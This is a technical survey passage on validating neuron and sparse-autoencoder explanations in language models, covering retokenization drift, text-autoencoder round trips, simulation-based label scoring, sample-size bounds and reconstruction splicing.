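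Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, doubt that making prompts fluent is worth the lower activations. They searched for prompts that strongly activate 486 latents of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, where a latent is the weight that the autoencoder gives to one of its directions. Their method first runs several separate searches that build prompts from tokens with high probability under the model, then refines the prompts by swapping tokens. It beat Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70.4% of the latents. Adding a fluency penalty to Greedy Coordinate Gradient lowered the activations, and three raters, one of them an author, found the prompts no easier to interpret. Prompts that activated a latent more than any example in the dataset were nearly always interpretable, even when they were gibberish.

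Gibberish may therefore be fine for guessing what a neuron detects, but it is much weaker evidence about what the neuron does on normal text. The "example" neuron's values above 5 came mainly from example-related phrases. Many unrelated prompts produced lower values, which a search for the maximum would never show.

Researchers can check an optimized input by writing it out as text, tokenizing that text, running the model on it and reporting the neuron's activation from that run. The activation measured during the search can be far too high if the search used free vectors or mixtures of tokens. A search over real tokens can also give a misleading value, because it can settle on a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce.

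### From tokens to text and back

A tokenizer turns each text into one standard token sequence, and decoding that sequence returns the text exactly. The reverse doesn't hold. With T for the tokenizer, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) gives the guarantee as

decode(T(x)) = x

but many other token sequences decode to the same x. The word "cat" with a space before it can be one token, or a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at", to take the example in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). If someone starts with one of the non-standard sequences, decodes it and tokenizes the text again, a different sequence comes back.

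This happens with text that models write, because a model can sample tokens that differ from the ones the tokenizer would produce for the same text. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the developers of vLLM, which is software for running language models, describes a model that generated "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". Tokenizing the word again gave "HAV" and "ING". The text is the same, but the model now has different embeddings at both positions.

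How often this occurs depends on the model. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, sampled 2,048 outputs from each of four models in each of three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. The highest rate was for Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics problems, where 5.2% of outputs came back with different tokens. The rate for the other three models never exceeded 0.4%, and at most 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. Yan and Murawaki found a much higher rate for Llama 2 7B, according to *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking. Typically fewer than 0.3% of tokens changed, but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one changed token. These two figures are compatible, because if each token independently has a 0.2% chance of changing, about a third of 200-token texts will contain a change.

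A change of tokens can affect a neuron test in two ways. If two tokens merge into one, every later token moves back one position, so a tester who reads the neuron's value "at token 40" may read it at the wrong word. The activations also change, even though the text is identical. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, split prompts into non-standard tokens and measured how far the vector at the last position moved in OLMo-2-7B. The shift shrank during training at most layers but never disappeared, and at the final layer it grew. They split prompts much more heavily than an ordinary round trip would, so the effect of an ordinary round trip is probably small. But they measured whole vectors, and a small shift in a vector can still include a large change in one neuron.

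The best protection is to save the token numbers and never rebuild them from text. vLLM added an option that returns them along with the text for this reason. When only the text is available, the tester should re-encode it and compare the two token lists before attributing a change in the neuron to the surrogate. Comparing only their lengths isn't enough, because the tokens can change while their number stays the same. "HAVING", for example, is two tokens both before and after re-encoding, but the tokens differ. *Look It Up* checks only the length after each sampled token, which works for its watermark but would miss such changes. Of the 274 differences that Dong and Qin found, 65 left the number of tokens unchanged.

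A more common mistake is to omit the special start token that many models are trained with before every passage. Text copied from a web page or a spreadsheet doesn't include it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that a model trained with this token performs much worse without it. Attention heads put much of their attention on the first position when they have nothing useful to bring in from elsewhere, and this model relied on having the start token there.

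Without a start token, the first ordinary word can take over its role. In an example from *House of Cards* (2024), a sentence begins with "Summer", and Llama-2-7B's vector at that word has some enormous entries. When a start token comes before "Summer", the enormous entries appear at the start token instead. In Gemma-2-2B, however, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found the enormous entries only when the start token was present. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models that never had a start token also treat the first position specially. A neuron's value is computed from these vectors, so it can change with a word's position, regardless of the word's meaning.

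Cutting the context can also stop a neuron from firing even when its label is correct. For example, a neuron labelled "references to judges" may fire on "she" because the text named a judge three paragraphs earlier, but not fire when the model is given only the last sentence. The original and the surrogate should therefore have the same start token and the same amount of preceding context, and the word of interest should not come first in either. If the surrogate has to stand alone, running the original passage alone as well separates the effect of the missing context from the effect of the new wording.

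### Texts compressed to one vector

A text autoencoder compresses a whole passage into a single vector, and a decoder reconstructs the passage from that vector. SONAR, from Meta, uses 1,024 numbers for a passage of up to 512 tokens. Its training included translation and also moved the vectors for the same sentence in different languages closer together. This training encourages the encoder to preserve meaning but does little to make it preserve wording, which usually changes in translation.

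*Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* tried SONAR on one of its own paragraphs. Most of it came back nearly word for word, including the main point about how the model works. But "embed in French and decode in English" came back as "decoded into French and encoded into English", which keeps the topic and both languages but reverses the direction. A smaller autoencoder did much worse and turned a list of three model names into "SONAR2, TomatoBox, and Text4Loaded".

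Vec2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, can recover text from the vectors of an embedding model that has no decoder of its own. One network generates a first guess from the target vector. The embedding model then turns the guess into a vector, and a second network uses both vectors, their difference and the text of the guess to generate a better one. This correction can repeat up to 50 times. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, vec2text recovered 60% of 32-token texts exactly, but only 8% of 128-token texts.

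Vec2text performs a round trip at every step and uses the error to improve the text. This error is a problem for a neuron test because it is measured in the embedding model, while the neuron is in another model. Two sentences can have almost the same embedding and very different effects on one neuron. Suppose a neuron fires on "shall" in contracts, and the autoencoder receives "The tenant shall pay the landlord" and returns "The tenant must pay the landlord". The returned sentence would score highly on any sensible measure of meaning, but the neuron's activation could drop from 4 to 0.

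A low ratio can mean either that the compression lost something important or that the neuron depends on exact wording. Restoring the original words one at a time can distinguish the two. If the neuron fires again as soon as "shall" replaces "must", only the change of wording had stopped it from firing, and a label such as "legal obligations" is too broad.

A high ratio can also be uninformative. If a text comes back word for word, with the same tokens, its ratio is automatically 1, whichever parts of its meaning the neuron uses. With vec2text on short passages, this could happen in more than half of the sample. The tester should therefore report the average ratio separately for passages whose wording changed. Because the words in those passages no longer line up with the original's, the tester also has to decide in advance whether to use the neuron's highest value anywhere in the passage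 or its value at a matching word.

### Shortened and paraphrased excerpts

Pruning keeps the original words and removes as many as possible. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) takes a passage that excites a neuron strongly and finds the token where the value is highest, the pivot. It then runs the model on the pivot alone, adds one token at a time to the left, and stops when the value at the pivot is at least half of what it was in the full passage. An invented example, with "landlord" as the pivot:

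| Text given to the model | Neuron's value at "landlord" | Preservation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant shall pay the landlord | 4.0 | 1 |
| landlord | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| the landlord | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| pay the landlord | 2.4 | 0.60 |

Pruning would stop at "pay the landlord", although 40% of the activation depended on the words it removed. Someone who saw only the remaining words might conclude that the neuron detects payments to landlords. The threshold of one half is a convention, and 0.9 would have kept more of the sentence. The procedure also can't remove a word from the middle, so it doesn't show whether "the" was necessary.

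Thompson and colleagues test individual words by trying 32 replacement tokens at each position and recording how far the neuron's value falls with the best replacement and with the worst. If even the best one causes a large fall, the neuron depends on that exact token. If only some replacements cause a large fall, the neuron responds to a range of words there. In their examples, a neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on the last few tokens, while one in layer 17 depended on words further back, so a single maximum length for excerpts would suit one layer better than the other.

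The problem with first positions is especially likely to affect pruning, because pruning begins by putting the pivot at the start of the text. If the model has a start token, the tester should include it at every step. Otherwise, the tester can put a few neutral words in front and see whether the ratio changes. A quick way to check the code is to delete everything after the pivot. In a model that processes text from left to right, later words can't affect the pivot, so the ratio should stay at 1, apart from rounding.

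The ratio itself can mislead when the neuron is never quite silent. Suppose its value is 2 on almost any text and 4 on the passage about the tenant. A surrogate about football would then get a ratio of 0.5 and pass the test in *Neuron to Graph*, having preserved nothing. Subtracting the neuron's typical value a₀ fixes this:

adjusted ratio = (a(x′) − a₀) / (a(x) − a₀)

The football text now scores 0. When a(x) is close to a₀, both versions of the ratio become erratic, so it's better to report the plain difference. A ratio well above 1 is a success for an input optimized to excite the neuron, but a failure for a shortened text, because the surrogate has introduced something the original lacked.

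People usually choose the passages with the highest activations out of millions, so almost any edit will lower the activation, even one that preserves what the neuron tracks. A ratio of 0.7 for a careful paraphrase therefore means little without a baseline, such as the ratio after deleting the same number of random words, which might be 0.2. Writing twenty paraphrases and reporting the best biases the result in the other direction. It helps to fix the paraphrases before running the model and to include some that keep most of the words but change the meaning, such as "The landlord shall pay the tenant". If the neuron fires equally on that one, it isn't tracking who owes whom.

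The tests so far use only passages on which the neuron fires. A short text can preserve the activation by repeating one trigger word, and it may then seem to confirm a label that is far too narrow or too broad. *N2G* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, combines a neuron's pruned excerpts into a graph of token sequences, uses the graph to predict where the neuron will fire in new text, and counts false alarms and misses. An excerpt that includes only half of the trigger would cause false alarms in this check, even if its preservation ratio were perfect.

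### Could the match ever be exact?

We can't avoid all these choices by requiring the substitute text to match the original's whole activation vector exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer language model, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last position, with probability one over the random starting values of the model's parameters.

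The proof uses the fact that every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. For two prompts s and s′, let d(θ) be the squared distance between their vectors when the model has parameters θ. Then d is also real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of parameters has no chance of hitting. It's therefore enough to find one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different vectors. If the prompts differ in the last token, switching off everything except the embeddings does this. If they differ earlier, an attention head can be set to copy the differing token to the end. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that the probability of the two vectors being equal is still zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

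The theorem doesn't cover functions with a sharp corner, such as ReLU, or models with parameters rounded to save memory. It also fails if two tokens have identical embeddings. In practice, even rounded models seem to have no collisions. The researchers compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector, fixes that token and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

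If the vector has to match exactly, no paraphrase or shortened text can pass. Even the original text would fail if it were tokenized differently, because "H" + "AVING" and "HAV" + "ING" count as different prompts under the theorem. Only a token-for-token copy of the input could pass, and a copy doesn't explain anything about the input.

A match on a single neuron is possible and easier to get than a match on a vector, but it is also much less informative about the text. A ReLU neuron is exactly zero on an enormous number of texts, and two unrelated passages can easily give it nearly the same positive value.

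Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a method fails to recover something about the prompt from an activation, the information must still be there. This is true in the narrow sense that different prompts produce mathematically distinct activations. But the closest pair of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.001 apart after the first layer, and later layers may not use a difference that small.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an arbitrary input generated to approximate a model's outputs need not resemble the original input at all. Bäuerle and Wexler saw a mild form of this when they searched for sentences that would reproduce the activations of a whole layer of BERT. They often recovered the original sentence from early layers, but with later layers "duties" could become "interests" and "sites" could become "venues". Some of these errors may be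 failures of the search, since a gradient-based method that Nikolaou and colleagues tried on GPT-2 small recovered nothing, while SIPIT recovered everything.

The tester therefore has to choose a tolerance, and can sensibly base it on how much the neuron's value varies when the text changes in ways that should be irrelevant to the explanation. If the landlord neuron ranges from 3.4 to 4.3 when only the heading above the clause changes, a substitute text that gives 3.6 is as close as the test can reasonably require.

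## Neuron labels: predicting activations from a description and putting the predictions back

A second language model has to turn a label such as "legal clauses" into predictions of the neuron's activations. The label can't replace a text, as a shortened sentence can, because running the first model on the label would only show how the neuron responds to those two words.

### Explain, simulate and score

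Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and showed GPT-4 the passages on which a neuron's value was highest, with the value at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on. Then GPT-4, acting as a simulator, used only the description to predict the neuron's value at each token of a passage, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

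An invented example, for a neuron with the label "legal clauses":

| Token | True value | Predicted value | True minus average | Predicted minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| tenant | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| shall | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| pay | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | 8 |
| landlord | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The products add up to 32. The squared differences from the average add up to 16 for the true values and 72 for the predictions, so

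correlation = 32 / √(16 × 72) ≈ 0.94

Doubling every prediction would leave the score at 0.94.

Most labels scored far lower than this. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported scores of at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons and described the vast majority of the labels as poor. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the method (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the model being explained was larger.

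These results are for GPT-4 in 2023, when it still wrote worse labels than people did and simulated neurons less well. Feldhus and Kopf list 11 studies that use the scoring method, and *NeuronScope*, from January 2026, still scores labels by the same correlation. Feldhus and Kopf's main objection is that the simulator is itself a model that nobody fully understands, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as well as the quality of the label.

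### Does the neuron fire on everything the label covers?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them more directly. Their "observational mode" checked whether each neuron fired on all the inputs its label covers and on nothing else. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label, and the researchers placed each one in a sentence. To find activations the label missed, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it.

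On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the inputs that its label covered (precision), and the label covered only 50% of the inputs on which the neuron fired (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and another labeled "color-related words" did not fire on "magenta".

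This test is strict because any activation above zero counts as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. Still, the correlation between the labels' original scores and F1 was −0.1. All 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, but picking the highest-scoring of these labels would not have helped to find the better ones.

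Vague wording is another problem with the labels. One label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels in the full set contained the phrase "related to".

How can a label score above 0.8 and still be wrong about a third of the inputs it covers? Huang and colleagues trace this to the choice of passages. The original score used only ten per neuron, five with the highest activations and five random ones. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the test can only reveal this if "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If a share s of all passages contain "2001", the chance of that is

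1 − (1 − s)⁵ ≈ 5s

With s at 0.1%, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time.

### Neurons that rarely fire

Any score that relies mainly on the top activations favours labels that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. "Pet" and "animal" both fit every picture that makes it fire, so only pictures of animals that aren't pets, such as bears and flamingos, can show that "animal" is wrong.

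They then tested 18 ways of scoring labels. They took the correct concept for a neuron and either randomly removed half of the inputs that belonged to it or added as many wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. With evenly sampled inputs, correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons in both tests. When half of the inputs came from the top activations and half were random, correlation fell for only 60% of neurons in the test that added wrong inputs. Accuracy and AUC (the chance that the neuron's value is higher on a random input with the concept than on one without it) also failed, while F1 passed. The failures occurred mostly with neurons that rarely fire.

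When a neuron is rarely active, a small sample can hide the errors of a label that is too broad. Suppose that a neuron has a value of 1 on one token in 1,000 and 0 elsewhere, and that its label covers those tokens and an equal number of others. Over a whole corpus, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.71. In a sample of 25 top tokens and 25 random ones, there is a 97.5% chance that none of the wrongly covered tokens appear, in which case the correlation is 1.

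Taking all 50 tokens at random doesn't solve the problem, because 95% of such samples would contain no token on which the neuron fires, leaving the correlation undefined. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders for image models, leaves cases with undefined scores out of its averages. This excluded at most a couple of cases per setup from the results for its standard autoencoders, but with rarer features or smaller samples it could exclude many units without really testing them.

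When a neuron rarely fires, a small error rate in the simulator can also give a good label a low score. Suppose the same neuron's label is exactly right, but the simulator wrongly predicts a 1 on 1% of the tokens where the neuron is inactive. There are then about ten false positives for every real activation, and the correlation drops to 0.30.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, dealt with both difficulties in a study where people, instead of a simulator, judged whether a concept was present in an image. They used importance sampling to avoid wasting judgments on irrelevant images. A model that needs little compute first predicts which images contain the concept. The tester then picks an image more often if this prediction and the neuron's activation suggest that the image will strongly affect the correlation. Each judgment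 is weighted to undo the resulting bias, so an image that was 100 times more likely to be picked than under even sampling gets a weight of 1/100. Top-and-random sampling omits this correction. Importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer judgments than even sampling for the same accuracy.

The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so for a rare concept most of their positive ratings would be false. The researchers combined the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. If the prior is 1% and two of three raters see the concept, a majority vote would count it as present, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 6%. If all three see it, the probability is 75%. Using the prior cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so asking the same language model three times would probably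 help much less.

Even with both methods, the scores are imprecise. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the supplement to a later version of the study, gives an expected error of 20 to 25% in the correlation with 180 images and three raters per neuron. The scores are accurate enough to compare labelling methods over many neurons, but not to rank two similar labels for one neuron.

Another remedy is to look for inputs on which the label is likely to fail. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave the example of a sparse autoencoder latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". Random text rarely contains "stop", so testing on it seldom shows that the first label is too broad. In its 2024 experiments, the group suggested taking counterexamples from texts that activate similar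 latents. It also found that labels based only on the top activations were too narrow, and that they improved when the explainer saw examples from the whole range of activations.

Fuzzing was one of these ideas that did not work. EleutherAI marked certain tokens in a passage and asked a model whether they were the ones that activated the latent. The model mostly agreed with correct markings, but it was very bad at rejecting wrong ones, even though the wrong tokens were random.

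More recent methods search for counterexamples during labelling. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has agents propose a label, test it on new cases, criticize it and revise it, with a default confidence target of 0.85. The final label has been fitted to those cases, so it still needs a test on fresh text. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) labels neurons in image models using contrasting examples and measures how well a neuron separates random images from images generated from its label. However, Oikarinen and colleagues found that generated examples favour labels that are too narrow, because a generator never produces every kind of input that a concept covers.

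Top-and-random testing is still in use. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) judged each label on 10 top-activating examples and 15 random ones.

### How many inputs are enough?

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived guarantees for labels that someone picks from a fixed list because they score best on a sample. The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one of them scores well by luck. For accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label correctly predicts whether the neuron fires, the following holds for all candidates at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

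|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n) )

Here |C| is the number of candidates and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.023. The winning label's true accuracy is then at most 0.046 below the best candidate's.

That looks reassuring, but accuracy is one of the scores that fail for rare neurons, because the prediction that they never fire is nearly always right. For AUC, the bound also depends on the concept's frequency ρ:

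√( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

With ρ = 0.001 and the other numbers unchanged, the margin is 0.73. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a margin this large guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 0.023 would take about 10 million inputs.

IoU is a better choice. It is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires and the label applies, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. It passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. In simulations with a concept that applied to one input in 1,000, Yan and colleagues found that IoU settled near its true value much faster than AUC. Its error depends on how many inputs activate the neuron or fit the label, so a tester can keep collecting inputs until there are enough of those.

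The guarantees require a random sample, which rules out top-and-random testing. They also require a finite list of candidates, and a label that GPT-4 writes after reading the test passages isn't from such a list. A tester could meet this second requirement by generating the candidates from one set of passages and scoring them on another. With a single candidate, the bound for accuracy in the example falls to 0.014.

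Yan and colleagues also measured how much a label depends on the particular sample. They drew 100 new samples from the original one, with replacement, and labelled the neuron again for each. Their method returns the smallest set of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. If that set contains "legal clauses", "contracts" and "rent", none of those labels deserves much confidence on its own.

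They prove a lower bound on the chance that this set contains the right label, assuming the right label is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. But the proof treats the 100 results as independent trials, although they all come from one original sample. If that sample is unrepresentative, all 100 results may be wrong in the same way. The experiments on real neurons used an image model, so it is unclear how large the sets would be for language models.

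A significance test is a much lower standard than these guarantees, because a label can pass it and still miss most of what a neuron does. In one setup in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the predictions were significantly related to the true values for 59.5% of the units, even though the average correlation was only 0.15.

### Putting one neuron's predictions back

All of these scores compare lists of values. To complete the round trip, one has to put the predictions into the model and run it again, which Bills and colleagues did for some neurons. They compared the resulting change in the output with the change from setting the neuron to its average value:

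ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted values) / (change with the average value)

They measured each change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. A score of 1 means that the predictions restored the output exactly, and 0 means that they were no better than the average. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score, and the OpenAI team mostly relied on it because it took much less computation. But the correlation doesn't depend on how well the simulator's predictions are converted from the 0-to-10 scale to the neuron's own scale, which has to happen before they go into the model.

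Huang and colleagues used a different test, which they call the intervention mode. They reasoned that if a neuron's label is "years", changing the neuron's value should change the year the model uses. They ran GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2000 is", saved the neuron's value, and inserted it while the model processed "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should output 2001. Other tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

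They found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, so they changed larger groups. Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as random neurons, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their actual activations tracked the relevant words did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer.

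The failure with single neurons doesn't refute the labels, since a model may represent a year across hundreds of neurons that each fire on years. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the labels, because neurons with the expected effect existed in the same layers and the labels mostly failed to locate them.

### Rewriting a layer from its labels

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) put predictions back for a whole layer at once. They replaced the feedforward part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with a transcoder that had 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at any token. An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence label for each latent. Given each label with a passage, Llama 3 8B rated how strongly the latent should respond to the last token on a ten-point scale. The 32 largest predictions, after an adjustment,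 replaced the true activations, and the rest of the model ran as usual. This took about 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages.

Paulo and Belrose had to adjust the predictions because Llama predicted far too much activity. For each latent, they mapped the distribution of predictions onto the distribution of true activations. If a latent is active on 0.1% of tokens, only the highest 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero. The label doesn't contain this frequency, so the adjustment used information that a reader of the label wouldn't have.

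They expressed the damage by finding partly trained versions of Pythia with a similar loss. Even with its true activations, the transcoder made the model only as good as one trained on 25% of the data. With all activations predicted from labels, the figure was 10 to 15%, about the same as when they set the layer's output to zero. Without the adjustment, the model was about as bad as a barely trained one. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

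Paulo and Belrose also replaced the activations of only some latents with predictions and kept the true activations of the others. The predictions did about as much damage as setting those latents to zero when they chose the latents with the best-scoring labels, and more damage than zeros when they chose latents at random. This is probably the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

The predictions did beat zeros in one version, where the researchers adjusted them to the true activations on the 10,000 test passages themselves instead of those on a separate set of 10 million tokens. The adjusted predictions therefore included information about how often each latent fires in the test passages. The researchers expect that an adjustment based on more predictions would work nearly as well without that information, but it was too expensive to try. Llama 3 8B is also a weak simulator by current standards,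 so the experiment shows only that these labels and this simulator couldn't rewrite a layer in English, not that it can't be done.

Good scores for individual labels don't add up to a good description of a layer, because inactive latents far outnumber active ones. At a typical token, 32 latents should be active and 32,736 should not. The simulator correctly identified about 80% of the inactive latents (its specificity), so it produced roughly 6,500 false alarms per token before the adjustment. Raising the specificity to 99% would still leave more than 300. The adjustment removes most false alarms, but it also removes many correct predictions.

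A test with equal numbers of active and inactive examples can hide how often a label's detections would be wrong in ordinary text. For example, if a simulator using the label detects 80% of activations and wrongly flags 1% of inactive examples (a specificity of 99%), it would make 80 correct detections and one false alarm on 100 active and 100 inactive examples. Nearly all its detections would be correct. In ordinary text, where the latent is active on about one token in 1,000, only 7% of its detections would be correct.

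Specificity would have to be about 99.9% to reduce false alarms to one per active latent. Paulo and Belrose scored each label on 100 inactive examples, which is far too few to check this. Even a label with 99% specificity has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms on 100 inactive examples.

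## Sparse codes and replacement layers: splicing the reconstruction into the model

With Paulo and Belrose's transcoder, Pythia performed only as well as a model trained on 25% of the data, even when the transcoder's latents had their true activations. The sparse code alone caused this damage, which a tester can measure without labels by splicing the code's reconstruction into the model. Researchers have done this most often with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

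### Training and splicing a sparse autoencoder

Gao and colleagues give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list of weights z, and a decoder turns z back into a vector:

z = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Each entry of z is a latent, and the encoder computes it the way a layer computes a neuron's value. The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

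loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared error makes the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty, weighted by λ, keeps most latents at zero. The directions usually have a fixed length of one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the directions. Some versions change the squared error. *SharedSAE* divides it at each position by the squared length of the activation there, which stops a few very large activations from dominating training.

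An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose h = (2, 1), the constants are zero, and the dictionary contains φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (0.8, 0.6). The code 2φ₁ + φ₂ reproduces h exactly and has a penalty of 3λ. The code 2.2φ₃ gives (1.76, 1.32), with a squared error of 0.16 and a penalty of 2.2λ, so it has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.2. If the model stores two separate features along φ₁ and φ₂, a large λ pushes the autoencoder to merge them.

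Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance and avoids the shrinking that the penalty causes. In large dictionaries, many latents also tend to stop firing altogether during training. Up to 90% stopped without countermeasures, compared with 7% in Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, which used countermeasures and had 16 million latents.

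For the splice test, the tester replaces the activation at every position of the chosen layer with its reconstruction. Many autoencoders rescale their input. Gao and colleagues, for example, subtract the average of each vector's entries and then scale the vector to length one. The tester has to undo this rescaling in the reconstruction before splicing it in.

### Comparing scores at equal sparsity

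Reconstruction gets easier as more latents become active. An autoencoder that can use as many latents as the activation has entries could reproduce the activation perfectly without finding any structure in it. Even an extremely sparse autoencoder could just be a lookup table. Gao and colleagues and *SAEBench* both point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent if it had a separate direction for each activation.

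Researchers therefore train several autoencoders with different numbers of active latents per token (L0) and plot the damage from splicing against L0. A method is better if it does less damage at the same L0. The dictionaries should also be the same size, because a larger one lets the same number of latents carry more information. Choosing 32 active latents out of 32,768 can convey about 362 bits, and choosing 32 out of 16.8 million about 650 bits, before counting the weights.

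The ranking can still change along the curve. *SAEBench* tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Below 100 active latents, the designs differed clearly in how much loss they recovered, but between 100 and 500 most performed about equally well. The paper recommends testing new methods at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. It found no single best value, because fewer active latents often make the code easier to interpret, while more improve the reconstruction.

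Autoencoders with the same sparsity and squared error can still lead to different model outputs. Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 small with 128 active latents, TopK autoencoders raised the model's loss less than other types with the same squared error.

They also proposed judging the rise in loss by how much training compute a model with the same loss would have needed. For GPT-4, this was 10% of the pretraining compute. That looks far worse than the 98.2% of loss recovered, partly because the zero baseline inflates the percentage recovered and partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher.

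The compute figure is easier to understand than a percentage of recovered loss, but it is still an average. A model with less training is probably somewhat worse on most text, while a spliced model might predict most tokens well and fail badly wherever the dictionary lacks a feature. The figure also comes from one layer of GPT-4 in 2024, so it is a poor estimate for current models and autoencoders.

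### Are the errors worse than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2's output much more than random errors of the same size did, and called the reconstruction errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim used fairer baselines and showed that much of that gap came from the choice of random errors.

They also lengthened the errors step by step and measured the KL divergence at each step. For conventional autoencoders at layer 6, the curve stayed close to the one for the fairer random errors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reached a consistent result, finding that the rest of the model responds to a reconstruction much as it does to a real activation. It moved GPT-2's activations gradually toward various targets and recorded the step at which the model's response changed most sharply. On average, this was step 52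 when the target was a real activation, 53 when it was the SAE reconstruction of one, and 65 when it was random.

An autoencoder's error may consist largely of features that the dictionary missed, even if it does only as much harm as the difference between two real activations. If features are directions, that difference is itself a mixture of features, as Lee and Heimersheim note in defending their baseline. If the autoencoder had captured everything the model uses, its error would do much less harm.

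The errors are also partly predictable. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. A tester should therefore check which texts have the largest errors.

### Training on the output instead

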